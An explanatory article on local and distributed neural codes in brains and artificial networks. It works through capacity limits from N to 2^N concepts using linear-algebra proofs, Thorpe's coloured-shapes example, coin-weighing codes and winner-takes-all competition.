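# Local and distributed neural codes: how many concepts N neurons can represent

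## Local and distributed codes

A neural code is the correspondence between the activity of a group of neurons and the things that activity represents. Neuroscientists study the codes that brains use. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside artificial neural networks, examine the codes those networks learn in training. Both groups use an old distinction between local and distributed codes. In a local code, each thing has its own neuron, much as each letter has its own key on a keyboard. In a distributed code, a pattern across many neurons represents each thing, and every neuron takes part in many patterns, much as the bits of a byte jointly represent a character. The two kinds of code differ in how well they tolerate damage, how they generalise, and how many things N neurons can represent, for which the usual answers range from N to 2^N.

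### Neurons, patterns and readouts

An artificial neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and outputs a single number, its activity. The equivalent for a neuron in a brain is usually its firing rate. A pattern is the list of all N neurons' activities at one moment. It is also a point in an N-dimensional space, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) calls activation space.

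A concept is anything the code must be able to signal as present or absent, such as an object, a word or a colour. Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" and usually mean a direction in activation space. M is the number of concepts, and k is the number active at once.

A pattern is useless unless something downstream can tell what it stands for. The simplest method is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the activities,

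w1·a1 + w2·a2 + … + wN·aN,

with weights that make the total an estimate of how strongly one concept is present. Where the patterns of two concepts overlap, the presence of one can shift the readout of the other, and that shift is interference. A threshold unit computes the same kind of sum but then compares it with a set value, and is on if the sum exceeds the value and off otherwise. The comparison throws away the amount, and with it any interference too small to carry the sum across the line. Competition goes further still. In a winner-takes-all arrangement only the strongest candidate stays active, whether the candidates are single neurons or whole patterns.

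The two capacity claims assume different combinations of these parts. If a network adds together the patterns of all the concepts present, and linear readouts must recover every combination, N neurons can represent at most N concepts. If thresholds and competition allow only one pattern at a time, N on-off neurons have up to 2^N patterns available. With 100 neurons, the limits are 100 concepts in the first case and about 10^30 patterns in the second.

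### The standard definitions

Most people still use the definitions from *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), a founding chapter of the "parallel distributed processing" (PDP) approach to modelling the mind. A local representation uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities. Fifty neurons that all fire for one grandmother and nobody else meet the first condition but not the second, so they are better described as a local code with redundant neurons.

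A distributed code can identify an item exactly even though each of its units stands for a whole set of items. Hinton and colleagues explain that the active units together identify the item that belongs to all of their sets.

Overlap between patterns allows distributed codes to generalise, but it can also cause errors. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it adjusts the connections from the active units. Many of the same units are active in the pattern for gorillas, so the network also becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions. Such generalisation is often reasonable, but when the facts are unrelated it produces errors, called interference. Orthogonal patterns (patterns at right angles to one another in activation space) would eliminate both the interference and the automatic generalisation.

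In a sparse code, only a small share of the neurons is active at once. When a local code represents a single concept, only one neuron is active, which is the minimum for any activity at all. A distributed code may be sparse or dense.

### Thorpe's coloured shapes

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised a small example that makes these differences easy to count. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) borrowed it, and *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note with the same title as the 1986 chapter, went through it code by code. The sixteen items in the example are four shapes, each in four colours (for example, red, green, black and white), and every neuron is either on or off.

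Thorpe's local code has sixteen neurons, one for the red triangle, one for the red square and so on. A later threshold unit can select any set of items from this seemingly wasteful code by giving weight 1 to the neurons for those items and weight 0 to the rest. A unit that fires for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles, is no harder to build than any other. The code can also represent several items at once, since a red circle beside a green square turns on two neurons. A weighted sum can detect anything red by adding up the four neurons for red items. Olah therefore warns that a linear probe, a linear readout that an experimenter fits from outside, would easily detect red in this code, although nothing in it should be called a red feature.

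The semi-local code gives one neuron to each colour and one to each shape, eight in all, and two of them are active for any item. Selecting everything red now takes a single connection. What has gone is the unit for black circles and white triangles. Write b, w, c and t for its weights from the black, white, circle and triangle neurons, and θ for its threshold. The unit has to satisfy

b + c > θ and w + t > θ, but b + t ≤ θ and w + c ≤ θ.

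Adding the two conditions on the left gives b + c + w + t > 2θ, while adding the two on the right gives b + c + w + t ≤ 2θ, so no such weights exist. Hinton and colleagues treat this as one side of the binding problem, the failure of a code to specify what goes with what. The other side appears when two items are present, because a red circle with a green square turns on the same four neurons as a green circle with a red square.

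In the semi-distributed code, colours share neurons with other colours, and shapes with other shapes. Olah labels the neurons so that A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square, which fits three neurons for colour and three for shape. One assignment that works is green = A and B, red = B and C, black = A and C, and white = all three, with the shapes assigned to D, E and F in the same way. A threshold unit can detect green by computing A + B − C, which is 2 for green, 1 for white, and 0 for red and black. When only one item is present at a time, the six neurons can represent everything the eight did. But if a green item and a red item appear together, A, B and C are all on, which is also the pattern for white.

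The dense code numbers the sixteen items in binary and needs only four neurons. Olah notes that a linear probe cannot in general select most colours or shapes from this code. Whether it can select a particular colour depends on which patterns that colour's four items get. There are 1,820 ways to choose four of the sixteen patterns, and a threshold unit can separate the chosen four from the rest in 88 of them, so a colour whose items got their patterns at random has about a 5 per cent chance of being selectable. If two neurons encode colour and the other two encode shape, every colour and every shape is selectable, but a threshold unit still cannot select a pair of colours whose patterns differ in both neurons, such as on-off and off-on.

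| Code | Neurons | Active for one item | Sets of items one threshold unit can select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 1 | 65,536 |
| Semi-local | 8 | 2 | 6,902 |
| Semi-distributed | 6 | 4 to 6 | 6,902 |
| Dense | 4 | 0 to 4 | 1,882 |

The last column assumes one item at a time and counts sets out of the 2^16 = 65,536 possible. Using fewer neurons reduces flexibility downstream, but not at an even rate. Going from eight neurons to six reduces it only when two colours have to appear at once.

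### Composition and superposition

Olah argues that the four codes mix two separate strategies, composition and superposition, although they look like stages from local to distributed. In composition, the code has independent features, such as red and square, and represents an item by combining them. The semi-local code uses only composition. In superposition, many items share few neurons, whether or not the items have anything in common. The dense code takes superposition to the limit, and the items it represents are again the sixteen colour-shape pairs of the local code.

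The two strategies compete because they draw on the same stock of states. N on-off neurons have 2^N states between them. If M features can combine freely, each of the 2^M combinations needs a state of its own, so M cannot exceed N. If the M items exclude one another, each needs only one state, and M can go up to 2^N, though retrieving them then takes something nonlinear. Ten neurons, with 1,024 states, have room for 10 freely combining features or for 1,024 exclusive items. Intermediate bargains exist too. Suppose that at most two features are ever active together. The combinations then number 1 + M + M(M − 1)/2, which is 991 for M = 44 and 1,036 for M = 45, so the ceiling is 44 features. (It is only a ceiling. Having enough states does not guarantee that any simple readout can tell them apart.)

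Distributed codes can generalise to new combinations of features and can represent more features than there are neurons, but Olah argues that more of one generally means less of the other, and his counting is hard to dispute. Which of the two suits a population of neurons depends on what can happen at the same time. Elhage and colleagues contrast visual neurons that respond to spatial frequencies, which must be able to represent white noise and therefore all frequencies together, with the task of reaching for one of several targets that are too far apart to reach two at once.

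Two research traditions use the word "superposition" differently. Paul Smolensky defined it in 1990 as the principle that a network represents several things together by adding their patterns, a definition that *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) takes up. In that paper's example, an image network's representations of an elephant and a pink ball add up to something close to its representation of a picture containing both. This is linear superposition. In interpretability, the word means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap. Thorpe's local code allows any amount of linear superposition but has no superposition in the interpretability sense. Psychologists also use the related term "superposition catastrophe", which *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?* (Vankov and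 Bowers, 2017) describes as a blend of distributed patterns so ambiguous that nobody can reconstruct the original patterns. The green and red that turned into white are a small example. From here on, "superposition" alone has the interpretability sense, and "linear superposition" means adding patterns.

### Activity, selectivity and direction

Much confusion about neural codes comes from failing to distinguish how many neurons are active, how selective each one is, and whether features align with individual neurons.

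A neural code can have either sparseness or selectivity without the other. Suppose 1,000 neurons represent 10,000 concepts, and each concept uses 20 neurons. Only 2 per cent of the neurons are active when one concept is present, so the code is sparse, but the average neuron responds to 200 concepts (10,000 × 20 / 1,000). If the same 1,000 neurons are instead divided into five groups of 200, each devoted to a single concept, every neuron is perfectly selective, but a fifth of the population is active when one concept is present. In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland (2010) also consider how unrelated the things that drive a given neuron are, a property they call perplexity, since a neuron may respond to ten kinds of dog or to ten unrelated things.

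The number of active neurons in a network can change with the stimulus. Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, imagine a network with one node per letter. When the network is shown one letter, a single node is active, which looks like a local code. Two letters activate two nodes, so the code would count as distributed if we went only by the number of active nodes, even though the network hasn't changed. Spratling and Johnson conclude that "local" and "distributed" describe how a network represents a particular stimulus. To count the concepts a network can represent, it seems enough to specify in advance what the concepts are (letters, or strings of letters).

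Alignment with neurons is a matter of direction. Let two features have strengths x and y, and give each its own neuron. Then turn the whole arrangement through 45 degrees, so that the activities become

a1 = (x − y)/√2 and a2 = (x + y)/√2.

Both neurons now respond to both features. An experimenter recording from either one would call it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Yet two linear readouts, x = (a1 + a2)/√2 and y = (a2 − a1)/√2, still recover the features without interference. The code has two features in two dimensions, and no superposition. Elhage and colleagues make the general point that all codes with orthogonal feature directions are equivalent for a linear readout, so a code can involve every neuron in every input and still hold no more features than dimensions. Olah calls this sense of "distributed" trivial and sets it aside.

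Even a simple 45-degree rotation can mislead people. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* discusses a four-neuron network trained to multiply two independent numbers x and y. A natural method uses the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, and neurons that work this way respond to x + y and x − y, which is the same rotation. Someone who varied x and y one at a time would find neurons that mix the two and might suspect superposition, even though the problem has exactly two dimensions. There is some pressure on networks to keep features on single neurons, because the nonlinear step usually acts on each neuron separately, but this doesn't guarantee that they will.

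Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example of real superposition by placing three colours in two dimensions, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). No rotation can put each colour on its own neuron. The colours also interfere, so pure green at full strength gives the readout for red a value of −1/2. Some mixtures share a point, such as a dark red of strength 1/3 and a salmon made of red at 1 with green and blue at 2/3 each. Ruling out mixtures of all three colours removes this ambiguity, but the code then cannot represent salmon or white.

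### The dispute over what counts as local

Psychologists who model reading and face recognition disagree about whether brains use local codes, partly because they disagree about what counts as one. *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning* (Page, 2017) defends local codes with a test based on peak response. Under this test, a model is localist for words if every familiar word has at least one unit that responds maximally to it, and if that maximal response signals the word. The unit can also respond more weakly to other things, and Page expects it to. For example, a cell for his great-aunt should respond fairly strongly to a picture of his grandmother, who looked like her, and hardly at all to one of the wrestler Giant Haystacks. The model can have more than one unit for the same word, and can use distributed representations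 elsewhere. Page rejects the term "semi-localist" because he thinks a model is either localist or not.

Jeffrey Bowers, on the same side, argued in 2009 that the question is what a neuron codes for, and that responding to several things does not settle it. He and Ivan Vankov later measured selectivity by taking a unit's activity for one input, subtracting its activity for each other input in turn, and keeping the smallest difference. They count a unit as local if the absolute value of that difference exceeds 0.5. This test is much stricter than Page's. A unit with activity 0.9 for its own word and 0.8 for a similar one could pass Page's test but would score only 0.1 on theirs.

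Plaut and McClelland keep the 1986 definitions, under which a code is local if entities and units correspond one to one and distributed if they correspond many to many. Whether a code is local or distributed therefore depends on the set of entities considered. Their example is a 1981 model of reading that has one layer of units for letters and another for words. The letter layer is local for letters but distributed for words, because each word activates several letter units and each letter unit responds to many words. They object that Bowers never defines "codes for". Their best interpretation is that the phrase refers to where knowledge is stored, since the model can no longer recognize "time" as a word if the unit for "time" is deleted from the word layer. They accept that this is true of the model's connections, but the standard definitions concern activity.

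Their deeper objection is to the idea of a neuron for "one thing". A person can recognise a slice of toast they have never seen before, so a dedicated unit would have to stand for a class of things. Toast comes in endless varieties, and however many units the theorist adds, some unit will group together varieties that need to be distinguished in some context. Giving every remembered slice its own unit does not help, because recognising a new slice would then depend on all those units together, and the code would no longer be local.

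This argument has force as a claim about how brains recognise toast, but it matters much less for capacity, where one can fix the list of M concepts before counting. The two sides still disagree about a population with one clear peak and a good deal of weaker activity around it. Page counts this as a local code, while Plaut and McClelland point out that it is hard to tell from a distributed code by activity alone. Both sides' definitions of a local code nevertheless give the same limit. Whether concepts and units must match one to one or each concept only needs its own peak unit, a local code on N neurons can represent at most N concepts.

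## Why adding patterns limits concepts to the number of neurons

A distributed code spreads each concept over many neurons, but this alone does not raise the limit above N concepts. The limit is the same as for a local code if the network adds the patterns of all the concepts present and weighted sums of the neurons' activity must recover each concept's strength exactly. Relaxing these conditions can add anywhere from one concept to exponentially many.

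### The proof

Write p1, p2, …, pM for the patterns, each a list of N numbers, and x1, x2, …, xM for the strengths of the concepts on some occasion. Linear superposition produces the activity

h = x1·p1 + x2·p2 + … + xM·pM.

If the patterns form the columns of a matrix P, with N rows and M columns, the formula shortens to h = Px. The weights of each of the M linear readouts likewise form one column of a matrix V. Multiplying the activity by Vᵀ, which is V with its rows and columns swapped, gives M estimates, Vᵀh = VᵀPx. These match the true strengths for every x only if VᵀP is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

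The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. The M-by-M identity matrix has rank M. The product VᵀP has rank at most N, because its output depends on only N activities. So VᵀP can equal the identity matrix only if M is at most N.

Each readout must give 1 for its own concept and 0 for every other. Suppose the third pattern were a mixture of the first two, say p3 = 2p1 − p2. The third readout gives 0 for p1 and p2, so it would also give 0 for p3, when it should give 1. The patterns must therefore be linearly independent, meaning that none is a mixture of the others, and an N-dimensional space can contain at most N linearly independent patterns.

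If N concepts have linearly independent patterns, each concept's strength can be recovered exactly from the sum, even if the patterns are not at right angles. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proved the corresponding result for codes that attach items to roles, such as letters to positions in a word, and add up the results. If the role patterns are linearly independent, a weighted sum can extract the item in each role exactly. For example, suppose two concepts have the patterns (1, 0) and (1, 1). The first neuron responds to both concepts, but a1 − a2 recovers the first concept's strength and a2 recovers the second's. This works because each readout's weights are at right angles to the other concept's pattern.

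The simpler method of using a concept's own pattern as its readout weights does cause interference. In the same example, the weights (1, 0) give x1 + x2 instead of x1. Smolensky calls this intrusion and shows that it grows with the overlap between patterns. Below the limit, overlap causes no interference if the network can learn the better weights.

### Three colours in a plane

Beyond the limit, no choice of weights helps. The three colours that Ivanitskiy and colleagues place on two neurons show what goes wrong. Dark red, at strength 1/3, produces the activity

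1/3·(1, 0) = (1/3, 0).

Salmon, which is red at full strength with green and blue at 2/3 each, produces

(1, 0) + 2/3·(−1/2, √3/2) + 2/3·(−1/2, −√3/2) = (1/3, 0).

The three patterns add up to zero, so raising all three colours by the same amount leaves the activity unchanged. Salmon is dark red with 2/3 added to each colour, so both produce the same activity. For the same reason, every grey produces the same activity as black.

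The best linear readouts for this code return each colour's strength minus the average of the three. Dark red and salmon both give 2/9 for red and −1/9 each for green and blue. The readouts preserve the differences between the colours but lose the overall brightness.

### Which premises do the work

The argument so far rests on five premises:

1. The patterns of active concepts add.
2. Strengths can be any real numbers.
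3. Any combination of concepts may occur.
4. Recovery is exact.
5. The readout is linear.

People often treat adding patterns and reading them with a weighted sum as the same thing. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call the first linear representation and the second linear accessibility. They distinguish the two because a network could add its patterns and still need something more complicated than a weighted sum to read them.

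Exact linear readouts impose the limit almost unaided. Present each concept alone, at strength 1. This yields M lists of activities, and it makes no difference whether the network would add them on other occasions. Use the lists as the columns of P. The readouts must still give 1 for the right concept and 0 for the others, so VᵀP is again the identity and M is again at most N. Making concepts rare, or even allowing only one at a time, therefore gains nothing while weighted sums have to be exact. (A readout that can also add a constant gains one concept. In the colour plane, 2/3 of the first neuron's activity plus 1/3 is exactly 1 for pure red and 0 for pure green or blue. It is also 1/3 for black, so the trick works only if some colour is always present.)

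If patterns add and concepts can have arbitrary strengths, the limit holds for any decoder. When M exceeds N, the matrix P has more columns than rows, so some nonzero mixture z satisfies Pz = 0. The mixtures x and x + z then produce identical activity, and no decoder can tell them apart. The same problem arises when negative strengths are forbidden. If every concept in x has a positive strength, adding a small enough multiple of z keeps all the strengths positive and leaves the activity unchanged.

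In theory, a code that does not add patterns can get around this second argument. One neuron can hold two arbitrary strengths between 0 and 1 if it interleaves their digits, so that 0.37 and 0.52 become 0.3572. This is impractical because a tiny change in a strength can cause a large jump in activity. If the second strength stays at 0.52, raising the first from 0.3999 to 0.4 moves the activity from about 0.359 to about 0.450. Some jump like this is unavoidable because, by a theorem of the topologist L. E. J. Brouwer, any continuous code that represents M arbitrary real strengths with fewer than M neurons gives at least two mixtures the same activity.

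Giving up the premise that readouts are exact is more promising, but allowing a small total error does not help if all concepts vary equally. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that for M independent concepts whose strengths each have variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean), linear readouts from N neurons have a total squared error of at least (M − N)σ². This is because at least M − N independent mixtures of the concepts do not affect the neurons' activity, so the readouts lose all the variation along them. With 200 concepts on 100 neurons, they lose at least half the total variance.

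Making features rarer does not change the share of their variance that a linear readout can account for. In Shi and colleagues' smallest example, two on/off features share one neuron with the patterns +1 and −1, and the best linear readout accounts for exactly half the variance of each, however rarely they occur. But rare features have very little variance, so the unexplained half may matter little, particularly when the error is spread over many readouts, which makes approximate recovery of sparse features possible.

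### Counting states

Olah gives a different proof by counting states. If M on/off concepts can combine freely, they form 2^M subsets, and each subset needs its own state. N on/off neurons have only 2^N states, so M cannot exceed N. This holds for any encoder, whether or not it adds patterns, and for any decoder, from a weighted sum to an arbitrarily complex computation.

This limit is also hard to soften. Suppose that the decoder needs to be right for only some of the subsets. Each state can stand for at most one correctly decoded subset, so being right for a fraction f of them requires f·2^M ≤ 2^N, or

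M ≤ N + log2(1/f).

A code that fails on half of all subsets gains one concept beyond the number of neurons, and one that works on only one subset in 1,024 gains ten. To gain more than a handful, the code has to exclude nearly every combination of concepts, which it can do if only a few concepts are ever active together. Olah describes the excluded combinations as holes in the space of combinations, which the network can use to store other features.

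The counting proof assumes that each neuron has two states. With L distinguishable levels per neuron, there are L^N states, and the limit becomes N·log2(L) concepts. A hundred neurons with sixteen levels each have enough states for 400 freely combining concepts. The first proof applies to neurons of unlimited precision, but only when concepts can have arbitrary strengths. Neither proof for unrestricted decoders covers on/off concepts in neurons with many levels, and such codes can represent more than N concepts.

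### One very precise neuron

In an extreme case, a single neuron represents all the concepts. The first concept raises its activity by 1, the second by 2, the third by 4, the fourth by 8, and so on. These increases are the patterns, and they add in the ordinary way. An activity of 11 can only be 8 + 2 + 1, so the first, second and fourth concepts are present. With unlimited precision, the neuron can represent any number of on/off concepts, in every combination.

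Different mixtures still collide if the strengths are arbitrary, since the second concept at strength 1 produces the same activity as the first at strength 2. Restricting the concepts to on and off removes these collisions, but a linear readout can't detect every concept. A threshold of 7.5 detects the fourth concept, but the first is present whenever the activity is odd, and no single threshold separates odd from even. A decoder has to check for the largest step, subtract it if it is present, and repeat with the next largest.

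With twenty concepts, neighbouring sums differ by only about a millionth of the neuron's range, so noise of half that size is enough to confuse them. *Some Remarks on the Erdős Distinct Subset Sums Problem* (2022) explains that M whole-number steps whose subsets all have different sums must total at least 2^M − 1. Powers of two reach this minimum, so no other choice of whole-number steps can reduce the range.

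The largest step can be smaller than it is with powers of two. The steps 3, 5, 6 and 7 also give sixteen different sums, and their largest step is 7 instead of 8, but their total is 21 instead of 15. For ten concepts, the minimum largest step is 309, compared with 512 for powers of two, according to *Positive Dual Certificates for Real Separated Subset Sums* (2026). The mathematician Paul Erdős offered $500 to anyone who could settle whether the largest step must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^M. Hasratyan and Ruszinkó (2026), in *New approaches to the Erdős Distinct Subset Sums Problem*, mention a claimed disproof by OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. A disproof would make little difference to a neuron, because the largest step must still be at least of the order of 2^M/√M, and the total range does not shrink.

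Trained networks sometimes find a related solution. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols drawn from a set of thirty. Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running state. There are 270 combinations of symbol and position, but a network with 48 units repeated 95 per cent of sequences correctly, and one with 64 units repeated 97 per cent. The networks stored each position at its own order of magnitude, in layers that the researchers compare to an onion.

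To test this, Csordás and colleagues edited the stored state by subtracting one symbol's pattern and adding another's, both at the scale of the chosen position. The two small networks then produced the edited sequence in 83 and 87 per cent of trials. Edits that assumed a separate set of directions for each position failed completely in these networks but succeeded in 91 per cent of trials with 512 units and in all of them with 1,024. The number of combinations of symbol and position, 270, lies between 256, where such edits mostly failed, and 512, but this may be a coincidence, since thirty symbols don't need thirty dimensions if only one of them can fill a position. That restriction also means that at most nine of the 270 combinations are ever present together, so the small networks benefited from sparsity as well as precision.

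### Three neurons that count

Unlimited precision is not necessary to beat N. Take three neurons that can count from 0 to 3, and four on/off concepts with the patterns

A = (1, 1, 0), B = (1, 0, 1), C = (0, 1, 1), D = (1, 1, 1).

All sixteen subsets give different sums:

| Subset | Without D | With D |
|---|---|---|
| None of A, B, C | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| A | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 1) |
| B | (1, 0, 1) | (2, 1, 2) |
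| C | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 2) |
| A, B | (2, 1, 1) | (3, 2, 2) |
| A, C | (1, 2, 1) | (2, 3, 2) |
| B, C | (1, 1, 2) | (2, 2, 3) |
| A, B, C | (2, 2, 2) | (3, 3, 3) |

The rank argument still applies. Since A + B + C = 2D, adding one unit each of A, B and C and subtracting two units of D gives zero. But when each concept is either on or off, two subsets can differ by at most one unit of D, so this combination cannot make two different subsets produce the same total pattern.

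A single threshold unit can detect each of A, B and C, but not D. In the sum a1 + a2 − a3, A adds 2, D adds 1, and B and C add nothing, so a threshold at 1.5 detects A whichever other concepts are present. Similar sums detect B and C. D is absent when the activities are (0, 0, 0), present at (1, 1, 1), absent at (2, 2, 2) and present again at (3, 3, 3). A weighted sum changes by equal amounts from one of these points to the next, so it crosses a threshold at most once. Detecting D takes a second stage, for example by detecting A and B first and then computing a1 − A − B.

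No choice of patterns would have let single threshold units read all four concepts, even though the activity encodes all four. Each threshold unit divides the space of activities with a flat cut. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, but three freely combining concepts need eight, one for each combination. Four planes cut three-dimensional space into at most fifteen regions, but four such concepts need sixteen. In general, M flat cuts through the activity space of N neurons can produce 2^M regions only if M is at most N. If concepts combine freely, single threshold units can read at most N of them, whether or not the code adds patterns.

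### Weighing coins

The three-neuron code is the smallest nontrivial solution to an old puzzle about weighing coins. Some coins in a collection are counterfeit, with a known weight that differs from the genuine one, and a spring scale gives the total weight of any set of coins. The problem is to find the fewest weighings, all planned in advance, that identify every counterfeit. Each weighing in effect counts the counterfeits in its set. A coin corresponds to a concept and a weighing to a neuron, and a coin's pattern has a 1 for each weighing that includes it. *The exact asymptotic constant in the metric dimension of Jaccard space* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) lists the smallest cases. One, two and three coins need one, two and three weighings respectively, four coins also need three, and five need four.

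A large collection of M coins needs about 2M/log2(M) weighings. Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved in 1963 that no plan can do substantially better, and that about 3.17M/log2(M) weighings are enough. *Finding Weighted Graphs by Combinatorial Search* (2012) recounts how Bernt Lindström later found an explicit construction that needs only about 2M/log2(M). If each neuron is a weighing and each concept is a coin, N neurons can represent about (N·log2(N))/2 on/off concepts in every combination. Lindström's method gives 12 concepts for 7 neurons, 319 for 100, and 5,120 for 1,023.

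The gain is only logarithmic because each count carries little information. Identifying every counterfeit among M coins takes M bits if each coin is as likely to be counterfeit as not. A weighing can return any number from 0 to M, but the count nearly always falls within a few multiples of √M of its average, so it supplies only about half of log2(M) bits. M coins therefore require at least about 2M/log2(M) weighings.

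A neural code achieves even this modest gain only if its neurons represent exact counts, sometimes in the hundreds or thousands. Because the region argument still applies to the readout, single threshold units can read at most 100 of the 319 concepts on 100 neurons, and reading the rest requires further layers of computation.

Every way past the limit has to give up exact linear readout, and each gives up something more:

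| Way past N | Concepts on N neurons | Premises it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of 1, 2, 4 and so on in one neuron | Any number, given unlimited precision | Arbitrary strengths, linear readout |
| Coin-weighing patterns | About (N·log2(N))/2 | Arbitrary strengths, linear readout |
| Interleaved digits | Any number, given unlimited precision | Adding patterns, linear readout |
| Few active concepts, approximate weighted sums | Depends on k | Any combination, exact recovery |
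| Few active concepts, nonlinear decoding | Depends on k | Any combination, linear readout |
| One pattern at a time | Up to 2^N with on/off neurons | Any combination, linear readout |

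## How thresholds and competition allow up to 2^N patterns

If only one concept is ever present at a time, every state of the neurons can stand for a different concept. N on/off neurons have 2^N states, because each added neuron doubles the number: every existing state can occur with the new neuron off or on. No code can represent more concepts than that, since two of them would have to share a state. (If silence has to mean that no concept is present, the maximum is one lower.)

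Exact weighted sums can still recover at most N concepts, so recovering more requires the nonlinear step that Olah mentions, for which a single threshold is enough.

### A threshold unit for any pattern

A unit fires for one chosen pattern and no other if it has a weight of +1 from each neuron that is on in the pattern, a weight of −1 from each neuron that is off, and a threshold of s − 1/2, where s is the number of on neurons. The pattern itself produces a sum of s, which exceeds the threshold. Each neuron that differs from the pattern lowers the sum by 1, because an on neuron that goes off removes a +1 and an off neuron that comes on adds a −1. A state that differs from the pattern in d neurons (a Hamming distance of d) therefore produces a sum of s − d, which exceeds the threshold only when d = 0.

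In the four-neuron pattern 1010, the first and third neurons are on. The weights are +1, −1, +1 and −1, and the threshold is 1.5.

| Neurons that differ | States | Sum | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1010 | 2 | On |
| 1 | 0010, 1110, 1000, 1011 | 1 | Off |
| 2 | 0110, 0000, 0011, 1100, 1111, 1001 | 0 | Off |
| 3 | 0100, 0111, 0001, 1101 | −1 | Off |
| 4 | 0101 | −2 | Off |

The recipe works for all sixteen patterns, including 0000. The unit for 0000 has four weights of −1 and a threshold of −1/2, so it is on only when all four neurons are silent.

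Geometrically, the sixteen states are the corners of a four-dimensional cube, and each unit separates one corner from the other fifteen. The limit of N concepts for single threshold units does not apply here, because M exclusive concepts need only M regions instead of 2^M.

Recognising concepts this way requires one downstream unit per concept. Kanerva (1992), in *Sparse Distributed Memory and Related Models*, compares this arrangement to ordinary computer memory, in which a 20-bit address selects one of about a million locations. With 1,000-bit addresses, nobody could build a location for each. If every pattern has its own downstream unit, those units form a local code, so the exponential saving applies only to the neurons that store or carry the pattern.

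Some properties of a pattern take far fewer units to detect. For example, N threshold units and a final unit can detect whether an odd number of neurons are on, which is true of half of all patterns. The first threshold unit fires if at least one neuron is on, the second if at least two are, and so on. The final unit adds their outputs with alternating signs. An arbitrary list of patterns may have no such shortcut.

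This scheme fails if two patterns appear together, as when green and red turned into white in Thorpe's example. If the concepts for 1000 and 0010 both turn on their neurons, the state is 1010, and only the unit for the 1010 concept fires, even though that concept is absent. The usual mechanism for keeping patterns apart is lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress one another.

### One winning neuron

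MAXNET, a standard network described by Leung (2007), in *Fixed Weight Competitive Nets*, implements the simplest kind of competition. At each step, every neuron keeps its own activity but loses a fraction ε of the total activity of the others. A neuron whose activity would fall below zero goes silent. Leung's example has four neurons and ε = 0.2:

| Neuron | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
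|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (winner) | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.442 | 0.422 | 0.421 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.192 | 0.096 | 0.008 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The least active neuron loses the most activity, because its competitors have the largest combined activity. The gap between any two neurons that are still active grows by a factor of 1 + ε at each step. Here, the gap between neuron 3 and neuron 1 grows from 0.2 to 0.24 and then to 0.288, while both activities shrink. Eventually the activity of the second most active neuron reaches zero, and the gap equals the activity of the most active one.

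Stronger inhibition speeds up the competition, up to a point. In the example, one step is enough to find the winner for any ε from 3/7 to just below 2/3, but at 2/3 or above every neuron goes silent at once. For N neurons, Leung recommends ε = 1/(N − 1), which keeps the most active neuron from going silent unless all the activities are equal.

If N neurons compete and only one wins, there are N possible outcomes, so the code is local. With 100 neurons, it can represent 100 concepts, as many as linear superposition with exact readouts. Competition between single neurons does not increase capacity by itself.

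### Several winning neurons

Suppose instead that k neurons win the competition and stay active, together representing the one concept present. The number of possible patterns is then "N choose k", the number of ways to choose k neurons out of N. With 10 winners among 100 neurons, there are about 1.7 × 10^13 patterns.

*On the K-Winners-Take-All Network* (Majani, Erlanson and Abu-Mostafa, 1988) shows how mutual inhibition can produce exactly k winners. Each neuron's output lies between −1 (off) and +1 (on). Each neuron inhibits every other with a weight of −1 and receives the same outside input, 2k − N. This is also the total output when k neurons are on, because k − (N − k) = 2k − N. If too many neurons are on, the total exceeds 2k − N and inhibition pushes all the outputs down. If too few are on, the outside input pushes all the outputs up.

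All the neurons receive the same push, so their order never changes and the neurons that started highest stay on. When the response curve is steep enough, the network can settle only if its total output is less than 2 away from the target. Switching one neuron on or off changes the total by 2, so exactly k neurons must win. In the paper's example, four neurons start at 0.3, −0.4, 0.7 and 0.1. With k = 2, the first and third win, which is one of six possible pairs.

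Majani and colleagues point out that a single unit can implement the competition by adding up all the outputs and sending the negative of the total back to every neuron, so the number of connections grows with N instead of N². *Modeling Winner-Take-All Competition in Sparse Binary Projections* (Li, 2019) describes a similar arrangement in an algorithm modelled on the fruit fly's sense of smell. The algorithm expands 50 firing rates into 2,000 units, and inhibition silences all but the most active 5 per cent. The 100 units that stay active serve as a tag for the odour, and there are about 10^171 ways to choose them.

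The number of patterns is greatest when half the neurons win. There are then roughly 2^N/√(πN/2) patterns, twice the approximation that Majani and colleagues give. With 50 winners among 100 neurons, there are about 1.0 × 10^29 patterns, or about one thirteenth of the 2^100 possible states. Requiring exactly half of these neurons to be on reduces the number of patterns by less than removing four neurons would.

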